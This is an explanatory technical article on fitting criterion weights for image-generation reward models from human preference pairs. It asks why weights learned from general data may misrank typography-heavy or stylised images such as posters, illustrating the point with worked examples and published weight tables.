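# Whether reward weights fitted on one preference dataset transfer to typography-heavy and stylised images

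## What are reward weights, and how are they fitted?

A reward model for image generation takes a text prompt and an image made for it and returns a number. A higher number means people are more likely to prefer that image to another made for the same prompt. Some reward models calculate this number from a written list of criteria, such as "the main subject is recognisable" or "the spelling of the requested text is correct". A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, scores the image on each criterion. The program then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. In the systems described here, a statistical procedure estimates the weights from records of people choosing between two images, so the weights depend on what those people had asked for and on what usually separated the better image from the worse.

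That dependence matters once the requests change. Suppose a promoter asks an image generator for a concert poster with the band's name, a date and a venue, and gets two. Poster A shows a stage in drifting coloured light, with finely rendered faces and fabric, but misspells the band's name. Poster B is flat and a bit dull, but every word is correct and legible from across a street. Only B is usable. A reward model whose weights come from general image preferences may still rank A first. If lighting and texture decided many of the comparisons in its data and spelling decided few, spelling will have a small weight and the other two large ones. The error would then come only from the weights, since spelling is on the list of criteria and the judge has read the letters correctly.

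Posters make up a small part of general preference data. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PosterReward* that design accounts for 9.9% of HPDv3, which they call the largest available dataset, compared with 29.4% for characters and 18.9% for architecture. They argue that existing reward models concentrate on overall aesthetics and overlook typography and layout, so they trained a new model for posters. They also doubt that any simple weighted average can capture how people judge a poster, which is a more radical objection than saying the weights are wrong.

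### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models have two main uses, selection and training (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*). In selection, the generator makes several images for a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. In training, the reward model scores the generator's images, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator to raise its average reward, less a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had already used a reward model both ways. They picked the best of 64 images, and they also tuned a generator directly by passing the gradient of the reward back through a late step of the image-making process. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained on four rewards at once, for agreement with the prompt, aesthetics,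 text rendering and visual naturalness. Combining several rewards requires deciding how much each one counts.

Reward models are fitted to preference pairs, each consisting of two images made for the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected its pairs through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the losing image with a new one and the user chose again. This produced over half a million pairs, on prompts that people had written for their own purposes. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) built its dataset, HPDv3, largely from the choices of screened annotators. Between 9 and 19 of them compared each pair on aesthetics, closeness to the prompt and overall coherence. The dataset also includes choices that users of the image generator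 Midjourney made among their own results, for a total of 1.17 million comparisons.

A preference pair records which image a person preferred, but not why. The two images usually differ in several respects, such as style, visible flaws, and how much of the prompt they get right. Su and colleagues point out that a reward model can therefore predict many choices from appearance alone. People also disagree. In the ImageReward data, two trained annotators gave the same answer about 65% of the time.

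A model of such choices needs room for chance. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction.

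Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The computer does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen image scored 2 higher than the other and 2.13 if it scored 2 lower, so confident mistakes affect the parameters most.

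### A single score or a weighted sum

PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, is a single learned score. One neural network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, another does the same for the image, and the score is the inner product of the two lists. Training adjusts both networks so that the images users chose tend to score higher. The original formula is a softmax over the two images' scores, which equals the sigmoid of their difference. HPSv3 takes the same approach with a larger vision-language model. Ma and colleagues also have it predict a spread around each score to allow for unreliable annotations.

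Whatever such a model has learned about lettering lies scattered across the parameters of a neural network. Nobody can look up how much spelling counts in PickScore, and changing it would take further training. A weighted sum separates the judging from the weighing:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the image's score on criterion 1 and w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on through the list. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

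P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

where each d is a score difference, the score of A on one criterion minus the score of B on the same criterion. This is logistic regression, the ordinary statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers. The outcome is whether the person chose A, the numbers are the score differences, and the weights are the coefficients. The textbook version also has a constant term. Here it has to go, because a constant would favour whichever image happened to come first in the record.

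The two concert posters can serve as an example, with three criteria and invented numbers.

| Criterion | Poster A | Poster B | Score difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and texture are rich and realistic | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| The main subject is recognisable | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.8 | +0.08 |
| The spelling of the requested text is correct | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.28 |

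The contributions add up to 0.55, and σ(0.55) is about 0.63, so the model predicts that 63% of people would choose Poster A. The posters differ most on spelling, where B is better, but spelling has a weight of 0.4 and so contributes less than half as much as lighting. With the other two weights unchanged, B would rank higher if the spelling weight exceeded 1.19.

Suppose the promoter's choice of B is added to the data. The model predicted 0.63 for A, but the outcome was 0, so the fitting procedure adjusts each weight to lower that prediction, in proportion to the difference between the two images' scores on that criterion. One step of size 1 lowers the weight on lighting from 1.5 to 1.18 and the weight on the subject from 0.8 to 0.74, and raises the weight on spelling from 0.4 to 0.84. The predicted share for A falls to 52%. A real fit repeats such steps, usually much smaller ones, over all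 the pairs until the adjustments from different pairs cancel out.

If both images in a pair have the same score on a criterion, the score difference is zero and the pair doesn't change that criterion's weight. For example, pairs of landscapes without text provide no information about how much spelling should count, no matter how many pairs there are.

Reward weights can also be fitted to one person's choices instead of a crowd's. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) fit a separate set of weights for each user with the same Bradley–Terry formula. They first compressed about 500 visual attributes into 50 dimensions, because several hundred weights per person would overfit the few pairs that one person supplies. The number of weights has to stay in some proportion to the number of pairs, and the two systems described next handle this very differently.

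### VisionReward

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote their criteria in advance, as a questionnaire. They divided image quality into five dimensions (alignment with the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion) and then into 18 narrower ones. Most of these got a graded scale, which the researchers split into yes/no questions. For example, the clarity scale, which runs from very clear to completely blurry, became four questions: whether the image is very clear, whether it is clear, whether it avoids being blurry, and whether it avoids being completely blurry. The full list for images has about 60 questions.

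Annotators rated 48,000 images on the scales, which yielded about three million question-and-answer pairs. The team then fine-tuned a vision-language model, CogVLM2, to judge images, using a sample with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers for each question. They used a separate program, VQAScore, to assess whether the image shows what the prompt asked for.

In the reward, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so the score difference on these questions can only be 1, 0 or −1. Five questions carry no weight and only determine whether other questions count. One is whether the image contains human hands, and the questions about hand quality count only if the answer is yes. So although the questionnaire is fixed, whether some questions count depends on the image, not the prompt.

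Xu and colleagues first fitted the weights by logistic regression on 44,000 preference pairs, which are the source data. Of these, 24,000 came from HPDv2, the predecessor of HPDv3, and 20,000 from ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward. With so many pairs for about 60 weights, overfitting was unlikely. However, some weights came out negative, so an image would lose reward for passing a test that the researchers had worded as a merit.

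They attribute the negative weights to correlation between the answers. A very clear image is also clear and not blurry, so the regression includes nearly the same information three or four times. It can give one answer too much weight and offset the excess with a negative weight on another. To prevent this, they set every negative weight to zero after each pass through the data and started the next pass from there, until the weights stopped changing. This is a positive-only constraint, which keeps every weight at or above zero so that meeting a criterion never lowers the reward. Because the negative weights are set to zero during fitting, the remaining weights can adjust to their removal.

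Correlation among the answers probably doesn't explain every zero weight. Xu and colleagues also list how each answer, taken alone, correlates with human preference, and a few of these correlations are slightly negative (around −0.05), including those for very distinct lighting and very beautiful faces. A weight of zero under this constraint can therefore mean either that the question added nothing to the others or that people in the source data leaned slightly against the quality it describes.

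### AutoRubric-T2I

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used criteria written by a model and only 256 preference pairs, drawn from HPDv3 in one version of the system and from Pick-a-Pic in another. The selection favoured clear-cut pairs on varied prompts, using an existing reward model to estimate how far apart the two images in each pair were and a clustering step to group the prompts by content.

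The criteria come from these same pairs. Gemini-3-Flash, a vision-language model from Google, receives a prompt, both images and the winner, and explains why a person would prefer that image. A follow-up instruction turns the explanation into general rules that could apply to other images, and another merges duplicates. The source data therefore influence both the criteria and the weights, since every rule comes from an explanation of some pair in the data.

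The usual judge is a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It receives the image, the original prompt and one rule, and is told to answer "yes" or "no". The score is the probability it gives to "yes", so a borderline case can get a score near the middle of the range from 0 to 1, whereas VisionReward would have to round it to 1 or 0. The judge is also told to treat a rule as satisfied if it mentions specific elements that the prompt did not request, which matters a good deal for lettering. For example, if the prompt is for a mountain lake, both images should score close to 1 on a rule about spelling the requested words correctly. The score difference is then close to zero, so the rule has almost no effect on the comparison.

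The next step fits the weights and prunes the list in one go. Kao and colleagues minimise

λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + the sum over all pairs of −log σ(z(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ))

where z is 1 if the person chose the first image and −1 if the person chose the second. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign before the logarithm. Taken literally it would reward wrong predictions, so this is evidently a slip.) The second part is the logistic loss from before. The first part is an L1 penalty, a charge on each weight in proportion to its absolute size, and λ sets the rate.

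Such a penalty sets the weights of weak criteria to exactly zero, where other penalties would only make them small. A weight moves away from zero only if the total pull on it from all the pairs exceeds λ. Kao and colleagues used a setting that amounts to λ = 1. Each pair's pull is the prediction error times the score difference. When the model gives a pair even odds, the prediction error is 0.5, and a score difference cannot exceed 1, so the pull is at most 0.5. If a spelling rule separates the images in only two of the 256 pairs, and the other criteria leave both pairs at even odds, the total pull is at most 1. That does not exceed λ, so the weight stays at zero however much those two people cared about spelling.

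The system keeps at most 20 of the surviving criteria, those with the largest positive weights. It excludes negative weights partly to keep the list legible. If they were allowed, satisfying a criterion could lower the reward, and a reader of the list would no longer know what the reward favours. The constraint also improved prediction slightly, while the unrestricted regression barely improved on weighting all criteria equally. The mechanics differ from VisionReward's. The published algorithm drops criteria with negative weights after the fit is complete and leaves the other weights unchanged until the next round.

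The next round starts with misranked pairs, in which the weighted sum of score differences favors the image that the person rejected. The program samples 16 of them, including both near misses and confident errors. Later rounds add pairs in which both images scored well but the order was still wrong. For each sampled pair, Gemini-3-Flash identifies what the current list of rules missed and writes new rules to cover it. The program drops any pair that has already come up more than four times, because the recorded choice may be noise. It adds the new rules to the retained ones, the judge scores all the pairs again, and the regression runs on the enlarged list. After ten rounds, the program returns the list and weights that did best on a separate set of validation pairs.

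Kao and colleagues put the total time at two to four hours on four graphics processors, nearly all of it spent running the judge and writing rules. The regression takes less than a second per round on an ordinary processor, so re-estimating the weights takes far less time than redoing any other part of the system.

In their appendix on limitations, they write that the weights fit the preferences found in the source data. They describe the wording of the criteria as "broadly applicable", but say the relative importance of the criteria may shift on out-of-domain prompts, which are rare or absent in the source data. Their examples are typography-heavy and highly stylised images. They propose either re-fitting the logistic regression on a few preference pairs from the new kind of prompt, with the criteria unchanged, or learning weights that depend on the prompt. They do not report measuring the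 shift or testing either remedy.

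## Why might the right weights differ from one kind of prompt to another?

Kao and colleagues warn that the relative importance of criteria may shift on posters or stylised pictures, which could mean either of two things. The mix of prompts and images may change, with more lettering and fewer faces, while people weigh lettering against everything else as they did before. Statisticians call this covariate shift (a covariate is a quantity used to make a prediction, here a score difference), and it changes how often each combination of score differences occurs. Alternatively, the preference rule may change, meaning that people trade the criteria off differently and so choose differently even when the score differences are the same. For example, somebody who doesn't mind a garbled shop sign at the back of a street scene may reject a poster for one wrong letter.

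Whether a person's preferences look like one rule or several conflicting ones depends on what the reward model takes as input. The person in this example has one consistent attitude to lettering, which depends on the prompt. A weighted sum with fixed weights receives only the score differences, so in its data that attitude looks like two conflicting rules, and the best-fitting weights depend on how many posters the data contains.

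### A new mix under the same rule

Suppose everyone applied the same linear rule to every prompt, with a weight of 1.5 on correct lettering and 1 on richness of lighting and texture. Take pairs in which one image has correct lettering and the other is richer, with a difference of 1 on each score. People would then choose the image with correct lettering σ(1.5 − 1), or 62%, of the time, for both posters and street scenes. The overall share would be 62% whether posters made up 2% or 50% of the pairs, so the fitted gap between the two weights would be the same. A shortage of posters can make the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it.

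A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that when the sample is large and the model is correctly specified, the ordinary fit, which counts every observation equally, is the best choice even if the new population has a different mix of covariates. If the model is misspecified, the best fit multiplies each observation's contribution by how common its covariates are in the new population, divided by how common they are in the data. These multipliers apply to preference pairs, not to criteria. Samples of moderate size fall between the two cases, and for them Shimodaira chooses the multipliers by estimating the expected loss.

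A weighted sum can be misspecified even if nobody's preferences ever change, because the value people place on lettering might not rise evenly with the judge's score. Suppose that value rises by only 0.2 as the score goes from 0 to 0.5, since all illegible text looks much the same, and by 2 as the score goes from 0.5 to 1. The weight for lettering would then be 0.4 if fitted on pairs in the lower half of the scale and 4 if fitted on pairs in the upper half. Older datasets may well have produced weights that reflect the lower half. According to Ma and colleagues, the generators behind HPDv2 go no further than Stable Diffusion 2.0, and more than half of the pairs used to fit VisionReward's weights came from HPDv2. Lai and colleagues describe text rendering as substantially better in recent generators such as Flux and Seedream. If so, the older pairs mostly compare one garbled text with another,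 while people using current generators are choosing between text that is nearly right and text that is fully right.

The L1 penalty in AutoRubric-T2I is another reason rarity can matter under a single linear rule, because it can give a rarer criterion a smaller weight even when people care about it just as much. Suppose the images in each of six pairs differ only in lettering, by a score of 1, and the better lettering wins five times. Without a penalty, the fitted weight is ln 5, or 1.61. With the published setting, it is ln 2, or 0.69. If there were sixty such pairs and fifty wins, the penalised weight would be 1.49.

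There is some evidence from language models on how far one can get by treating a new domain as covariate shift alone. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on preference pairs from a source domain together with texts from a target domain for which nobody has recorded any choices. Training pushes the model to represent the two kinds of text so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart. They prove the bound

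error on target ≤ error on source + (K/2) × W

where K limits how steeply the reward can change and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move one distribution of texts onto the other. The proof assumes a single true reward function for both domains, so it covers a changed mix but not a changed rule.

Their experiments fit this reading. In one, they translated English questions and answers into Korean and kept the original human choices, so the preference rule stayed the same. On legal advice, accuracy rose from 60% with English training alone to 68%, compared with 69% for a model trained on the Korean pairs. In another, they trained on ratings of short fragments of argument and tested on whole student essays. The correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.52 to 0.58, while a model trained on essay ratings reached 0.86. People may grade essays by a different rule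 from fragments, although the greater length could also explain part of the gap. For posters, this would mean that a large collection without recorded choices can at best correct for a changed mix, because it contains no information about how people trade spelling off against looks.

### One set of weights for two rules

Now suppose that people do follow different rules for different kinds of prompt. In this invented example, each pair has one image with correct lettering and one that is richer. The correct image wins 45% of the time on general prompts and 85% on typographic ones. If 2.3% of the pairs come from typographic prompts, the correct image wins 0.977 × 45% + 0.023 × 85%, or 45.9%, of all pairs. A fit that ignores the prompt matches this pooled rate, so it gives richness slightly more weight than lettering and wrongly ranks the richer poster first.

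| Share of typographic pairs | Correct lettering wins | Fitted weight on lettering minus weight on richness | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | −0.20 | Richer image |
| 2.3% | 45.9% | −0.16 | Richer image |
| 9.9% | 49.0% | −0.04 | Richer image |
| 12.5% | 50.0% | 0 | Neither |
| 50% | 65.0% | +0.62 | Correct lettering |
| 100% | 85.0% | +1.73 | Correct lettering |

The fitted gap changes sign only when typographic pairs exceed 12.5% of the data. At 2.3%, it is about 2% of the way from the value that suits general prompts to the value that suits posters. Collecting more pairs in the same proportions won't move it further, because that makes the estimate of the pooled rate more precise but leaves the rate itself at 45.9%.

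A test on the same mix would not reveal much either. The pooled weights predict the choice correctly in 54.1% of these pairs, and a rule that switched sides on typographic prompts would get 55.7%, a difference that is easy to overlook. On the typographic pairs alone, though, the pooled weights are right 15% of the time and the switching rule is right 85% of the time.

The example probably exaggerates the danger because it assumes that general prompts produce this kind of pair as often as typographic prompts do. Most general prompts don't ask for any words, so AutoRubric-T2I's judge should pass both images on spelling, and those pairs would drop out of the comparison. If general prompts produced such pairs less than about a sixth as often as typographic ones, the fitted gap would have the correct sign even with 2.3% typographic prompts in the data. At a tenth as often, typographic prompts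 would account for 19% of the relevant pairs and the fitted gap would be +0.10. That is still far from the 1.73 that suits posters, and a moderately larger lead in richness would outweigh it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses such compromises more generally, using preference data with hidden context, which is anything that affects the choice but isn't given to the model, such as who the annotator was. For a model with fixed weights, the kind of prompt is also hidden context. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry fit combines the contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. Borda count depends on how often an option wins, not on how strongly people prefer it. In the poster example, averaging the strength of preference in the two groups (−0.20 and +1.73) would favour correct lettering once more than 10.4%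 of pairs were typographic, whereas counting wins requires 12.5%. The theorem applies to models that can give every option its own score. A weighted sum of twenty criteria is less flexible, so its compromise can be less accurate.

### How much lettering and style the datasets contain

The figure of 2.3% comes from MonetBench, a set of test prompts that Xu and colleagues made for VisionReward. They sampled 4,038 prompts from three preference datasets, half of them from Pick-a-Pic and the rest from ImageRewardDB and HPDv2. The language model ChatGLM sorted these prompts by the kind of difficulty they pose for a generator, then wrote 1,000 new ones in roughly the same proportions. The "Writing" category has 23 of the new prompts and "Style & Format" has 187. No other category has more than 187.

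These counts are approximate. Xu and colleagues rounded the proportions to small whole numbers, giving writing one part in 43 and style eight, which is why counting, famous places and two other categories also have exactly 23 prompts. The true share of writing prompts in the source datasets could be up to 50% higher or lower than that. ChatGLM's sorting adds some uncertainty, because a prompt for a watercolour poster with a title could reasonably count as either writing or style.

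HPDv3 contains more design, 9.9% by Lai and colleagues' count, and another 18.2% is art. Even if every design pair involved the trade-off in the invented example, the pooled fit would still rank the wrong poster first if general prompts produced that trade-off just as often. Many of the design pairs probably don't involve it. Ma and colleagues based some of HPDv3's prompts on internet photographs, which they collected in twelve categories, in the proportions found in JourneyDB, a collection of images and prompts from Midjourney users. They kept the top tenth of each category by aesthetic score and used captions written by vision-language models as prompts. A further 103,700 prompts came from HPDv2, which drew on sources such as COCO Captions, a set of descriptions of everyday photographs. None of these steps would raise the number of prompts in which the wording has to be exact.

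Some posters are closer to this material than others. Lai and colleagues found film posters, with their many portraits, similar enough to HPSv3's training data to use HPSv3 for a first round of filtering. They filtered commercial and public-service designs by other means. Weights fitted to general preferences may therefore be less wrong for a film poster than for a safety notice.

At a rate of 2.3%, a random draw of 256 pairs would contain about six from writing prompts, and roughly one draw in fifteen would contain two or fewer. With so few, the L1 penalty could set the weight on lettering to zero. Even if people preferred the image with better lettering in five of the six pairs, and the other criteria left all six at even odds, the weight would stay at zero unless the judge's lettering scores for the two images typically differed by more than 0.5. Shimodaira's correction would help only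 a little with so few pairs. To fit weights for a population with half typographic prompts, each typographic pair would have to count as much as 42 general ones, so the choices of about six people would influence the weights as much as those of the other 250.

Kao and colleagues did not draw their pairs at random, however, so six is only a rough estimate. They favoured varied prompts, which should increase the share of rare kinds, but they also favoured clear-cut pairs, which could reduce the share of posters. If the reward model used for this selection gives little weight to lettering, it would score a poster that people chose because the words were right about the same as the rejected image, making the pair less likely to be included.

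At 187 in 1,000, stylised prompts would account for about 48 of a random draw of 256 pairs, which is plenty to influence a weight. Stylised pictures can require the opposite of what photographs require, since the fine, realistic detail that improves a portrait is usually a fault in pixel art. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the more realistically detailed image wins 70% of the time on ordinary prompts and 30% of the time on stylised ones. The pooled rate is 62.5%, which gives realistic detail a weight of 0.51. Ordinary prompts alone would give 0.85, and stylised prompts alone −0.85. The pooled weight is therefore too low for ordinary prompts and has the wrong sign for stylised ones. If weights were constrained to be positive, even a fit on stylised pairs alone could not produce the negative weight they need.

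Much of this conflict depends on how the criteria are worded. "The details are realistic" suits photographs but not pixel art, whereas "the level of detail suits the requested style" can hold for both, and the judge in AutoRubric-T2I is given the prompt it needs to assess this. If every criterion were phrased this way, one set of weights might work for all styles, and a shift in the prompts would be close to pure covariate shift. Careful wording also helps with lettering, but only up to a point. A criterion can cover whether the requested words are correct, but it is harder to word one so that a mistake lowers the score more on a poster than on a distant shop sign. Leaving more to the judge also makes the result depend more on the judge being right.

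### What the pairs leave undetermined

The examples so far assume that the data contain the relevant comparisons. When they don't, the fit cannot determine the weight, and statisticians call the parameter "not identified". If both images in every pair score the same on a criterion, its weight could be 0, 5 or −5 without changing any prediction. The L1 penalty would set the weight to zero, because that value has the smallest penalty. This zero reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't show that people are indifferent to the criterion.

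Two criteria that always differ together leave a similar gap. If the sharper image in every source pair also had more legible lettering, by the same margin, only the sum of the two weights would affect the predictions. Any split of a total of 1 into non-negative weights, whether all to sharpness, all to legibility or half to each, would give the same loss and the same L1 penalty. The split would matter for a flat, two-colour poster, where the lettering can be perfectly legible but there is no fine detail to make sharp. The correlated questions that gave VisionReward its negative weights are a milder case of the same problem.

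In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied how a simulated robot behaves on terrain its designer didn't anticipate. An engineer writes a reward function that sends the robot to a target and favours dirt paths over grass. She doesn't think of lava, and the training maps contain none. On those maps, a reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it would produce the same behaviour, so the reward she wrote is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. A robot that optimises that reward as written drives through the lava on a test map.

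Their remedy is to treat the written reward as an observation about what the engineer wants on the maps she had in mind. They assume

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour they produce on the training maps)

where β stands for how good she is at designing rewards. Working backwards from the weights she wrote gives a whole distribution of weights she might have meant, and this distribution is wide for lava. The robot then plans cautiously and goes around. In a second test, two sensors that had always agreed during training came apart, so that some cells looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The literal robot headed for those cells, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised.

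Reward weights for images are fitted to people's choices rather than written by an engineer, but the same reasoning applies. Weights fitted to landscapes and portraits are evidence about how people judge those images, and may not hold for posters. An equivalent precaution would be to rank two posters under many sets of weights that fit the source data about equally well, and to trust the ranking only if most of them agree. This would flag a criterion whose weight the source data left undetermined. It would be less useful in the pooled example, where there could be enough data to estimate the weights precisely but at values that are wrong for posters.

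The way researchers choose pairs can also make weights harder to identify. If one image is better on every criterion, any set of positive weights ranks the pair correctly, so the pair provides little information about how much spelling matters relative to lighting. Pairs in which the criteria conflict are the most useful, but people tend to disagree about them. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on annotated pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%, and a pair that splits viewers 45 to 55 would rarely pass such a filter. Kao and colleagues also prefer clear-cut pairs. Both choices reduce noise, which is a good reason to make them, but they probably also leave fewer of the pairs that would show what people will give up for correct lettering.

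### Weights and the range of the scores

A weight measures an attribute's importance only relative to how much the options differ on it. Rent hardly matters to someone choosing between flats whose rents differ by 20 euros, but it may decide the choice if they differ by 1,000 euros, even though the person values a euro the same in both cases. In decision analysis, the study of structured choices between options with several attributes, analysts often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weight is then the value of moving from the worst to the best, so it has to grow when the range does.

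Posters usually differ more in lettering than street scenes do, but if a judge scores on a fixed scale, spelling needs a larger weight for posters only if people also react more strongly to the same difference in score. With a spelling weight of 0.4, as in the concert-poster example, a difference of 0.05 between two street scenes contributes 0.02, while a difference of 0.7 between two posters contributes 0.28. Spelling therefore has fourteen times as much influence on the posters with the same weight. Suppose instead that a program rescales the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 within each kind of prompt. If the differences in this example span the original ranges, the weight on spelling has to be fourteen times as large for posters as for street scenes to express the same preference. Weights from two systems that scale their scores differently are therefore not directly comparable.

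Some differences in weights don't affect rankings. People may agree more easily about a misspelling than about a mood, and so choose more consistently among posters than among landscapes. If they do, a separate fit on posters would give larger weights throughout. Doubling every weight makes the predicted probabilities more extreme but leaves the order of the images unchanged. Showing that weights fitted on general prompts rank posters wrongly would therefore require finding that the ratios between weights differ in the two fits.

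Fitting weights to people's choices between actual posters is probably a better way to learn how much spelling should count than asking people to rate its importance. In theory, weights should change with the range of the options. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of obtaining weights in two experiments and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to this range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted too little with both methods they tested, though the bias was smaller when a regression inferred the weights than when people stated the ratios directly.

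## What do published weights say about lettering and style?

Xu et al. and Kao et al. both publish their fitted weights, so readers can look up how much weight these reward models give to correct lettering or a particular style. All of the published weights come from general preference data, and neither team reports a second set fitted on posters.

### VisionReward's weights

Most of VisionReward's yes/no questions are steps on a graded scale, so the weights are easiest to read scale by scale. The sum of a scale's weights is how much an image's score rises when it moves from the lowest step to the highest.

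| What the questions cover | Total weight | Largest single weight |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 2.354 | 2.354 |
| Richness | 0.894 | 0.583 (not empty) |
| Clarity | 0.216 | 0.068 (clear) |
| Prominence of the main subject | 0.201 | 0.131 (prominent) |
| Symmetry | 0.171 | 0.102 (not asymmetrical) |
| Human bodies | 0.167 | 0.082 (completely correct) |
| Brightness of colours | 0.153 | 0.077 (not dark) |
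| Refinement of detail | 0.142 | 0.115 (not fragmented) |
| Faces, hands, emotion, beauty of colours, safety | 0.300 | 0.077 (no serious errors in the face) |
| Realism of detail, lighting, background, coordination of objects | 0 | 0 |

Prompt match has a larger weight than everything else combined, 2.354 against 2.244. If two images differ only in that one passes as "not empty", the model predicts that 64% of people will choose that image, since σ(0.583) is 0.64. If they differ only in prompt match, the prediction is 91% when one image scores 1 and the other 0. That rarely happens, because the score is a probability and not a yes or no. It is computed with VQAScore, which *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced, as the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows the text of the prompt. A lead of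 0.1 in prompt match adds 0.235 to an image's reward, about as much as passing "not monotonous" (0.211).

None of the image questions is about lettering. A misspelling can lower the reward through the prompt-match question, or incidentally through another question, such as whether the image looks fragmented. But the prompt-match question covers the whole prompt, so one wrong letter in a band's name is a small detail next to the stage, the crowd and the colours. Lai and colleagues made textual accuracy one of their five dimensions for judging posters, separate from fidelity to the prompt.

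The video version of VisionReward has three questions on lettering. The weights are 0.145 for the presence of any letters, 0.058 for all the letters being correct, and 0 for having no obvious errors. If the judge answers no to all three for a video without letters, as the order of the options implies, a video with perfect lettering gains 0.203 over one with none. About 70% of that gain is for the presence of letters, and a video full of misspellings would get that part too. Taken alone, each answer has nearly the same correlation with human preference, between 0.10 and 0.12, which suggests that the questions mostly distinguish videos with letters from videos without. Xu and colleagues fitted the video weights on 1,795 pairs. Text is the smallest of the thirteen categories of difficulty in their video benchmark, so probably few of these pairs came from requests for specific words.

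All four questions about realistic detail have a weight of 0, so a flat illustration is not directly penalised for being unrealistic. Yet each of the four answers correlates positively with preference on its own (0.10 to 0.18). Realism may add nothing once the model has the answers on clarity and fragmentation, or people may have liked it in photographs and disliked it in illustrations, so that the two effects partly cancelled. The table is consistent with both explanations. It has no question about whether the style suits the request, so that is also left to prompt match.

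### The two concert posters under VisionReward's weights

The two concert posters show how these weights affect a plain design's score. Poster A is lavish and misspells the band's name. Suppose Poster B is now as sparse as possible, with correctly spelled black words on a white sheet. Suppose also that the judge calls A very rich and gives both posters the same answers on everything except richness and prompt match. This example applies the real weights to invented answers.

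If the judge rates B as empty, B fails all four richness questions and loses 0.583 + 0.211 + 0.044 + 0.056 = 0.894. It then needs a prompt-match lead of 0.894 / 2.354, or 0.38, to make up the loss. This lead shrinks quickly if the judge is less strict.

| How the judge sees Poster B | Reward lost on richness | Lead in prompt match needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.894 | 0.38 |
| Monotonous but not empty | 0.311 | 0.13 |
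| Ordinary | 0.100 | 0.04 |
| Rich | 0.056 | 0.02 |

Suppose the correct spelling gives B a lead of 0.2. The model then predicts that 54% of people will choose B if the judge calls it monotonous but not empty. Changing that one answer to "empty" lowers the prediction to 40% and reverses the ranking.

VisionReward penalises plain posters less than its total weight for richness suggests, because most of that weight applies at the bottom of the scale, where an image is empty or monotonous. A poster of ordinary richness loses only 0.100 relative to a very rich one. The larger penalties are a risk only for designs with a lot of white space. Xu and colleagues found the judge 99.7% accurate on the "not empty" question and 77% accurate on "not monotonous", but they tested it on general images. Emptiness in those images usually means that the generator failed, while on a poster it may be deliberate.

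The size of B's lead is also unknown. If a misspelled name barely lowers VQAScore, the correct spelling might give B a lead of only 0.02, and B would lose even to a slightly richer poster. The weights don't show how large the lead is, because they apply only after the images have been scored.

### AutoRubric-T2I's four lists

Kao and colleagues publish four lists of criteria with their weights. They ran two judges, Qwen3-VL-8B and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, each on pairs from HPDv3 and on pairs from Pick-a-Pic.

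| Judge | Source data | Criteria | Criterion with the largest weight | Criteria that mention text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HPDv3 | 19 | Realistic, sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere (1.52) | Two that rank text errors below other faults (0.76 and 0.61) |
| 8B | Pick-a-Pic | 22 | One unified subject, not scattered tags or letters, when the prompt requests a phrase (1.47) | The same one, and accurate rendering of requested strings (0.60) |
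| 32B | HPDv3 | 15 | Detailed, realistic textures (2.03) | No watermarks or garbled text (0.55) |
| 32B | Pick-a-Pic | 20 | True material of well-known objects (1.84) | Requested text, names and logos spelled correctly and legible (0.41) |

(The second list has two more criteria than the stated maximum of 20. Kao and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

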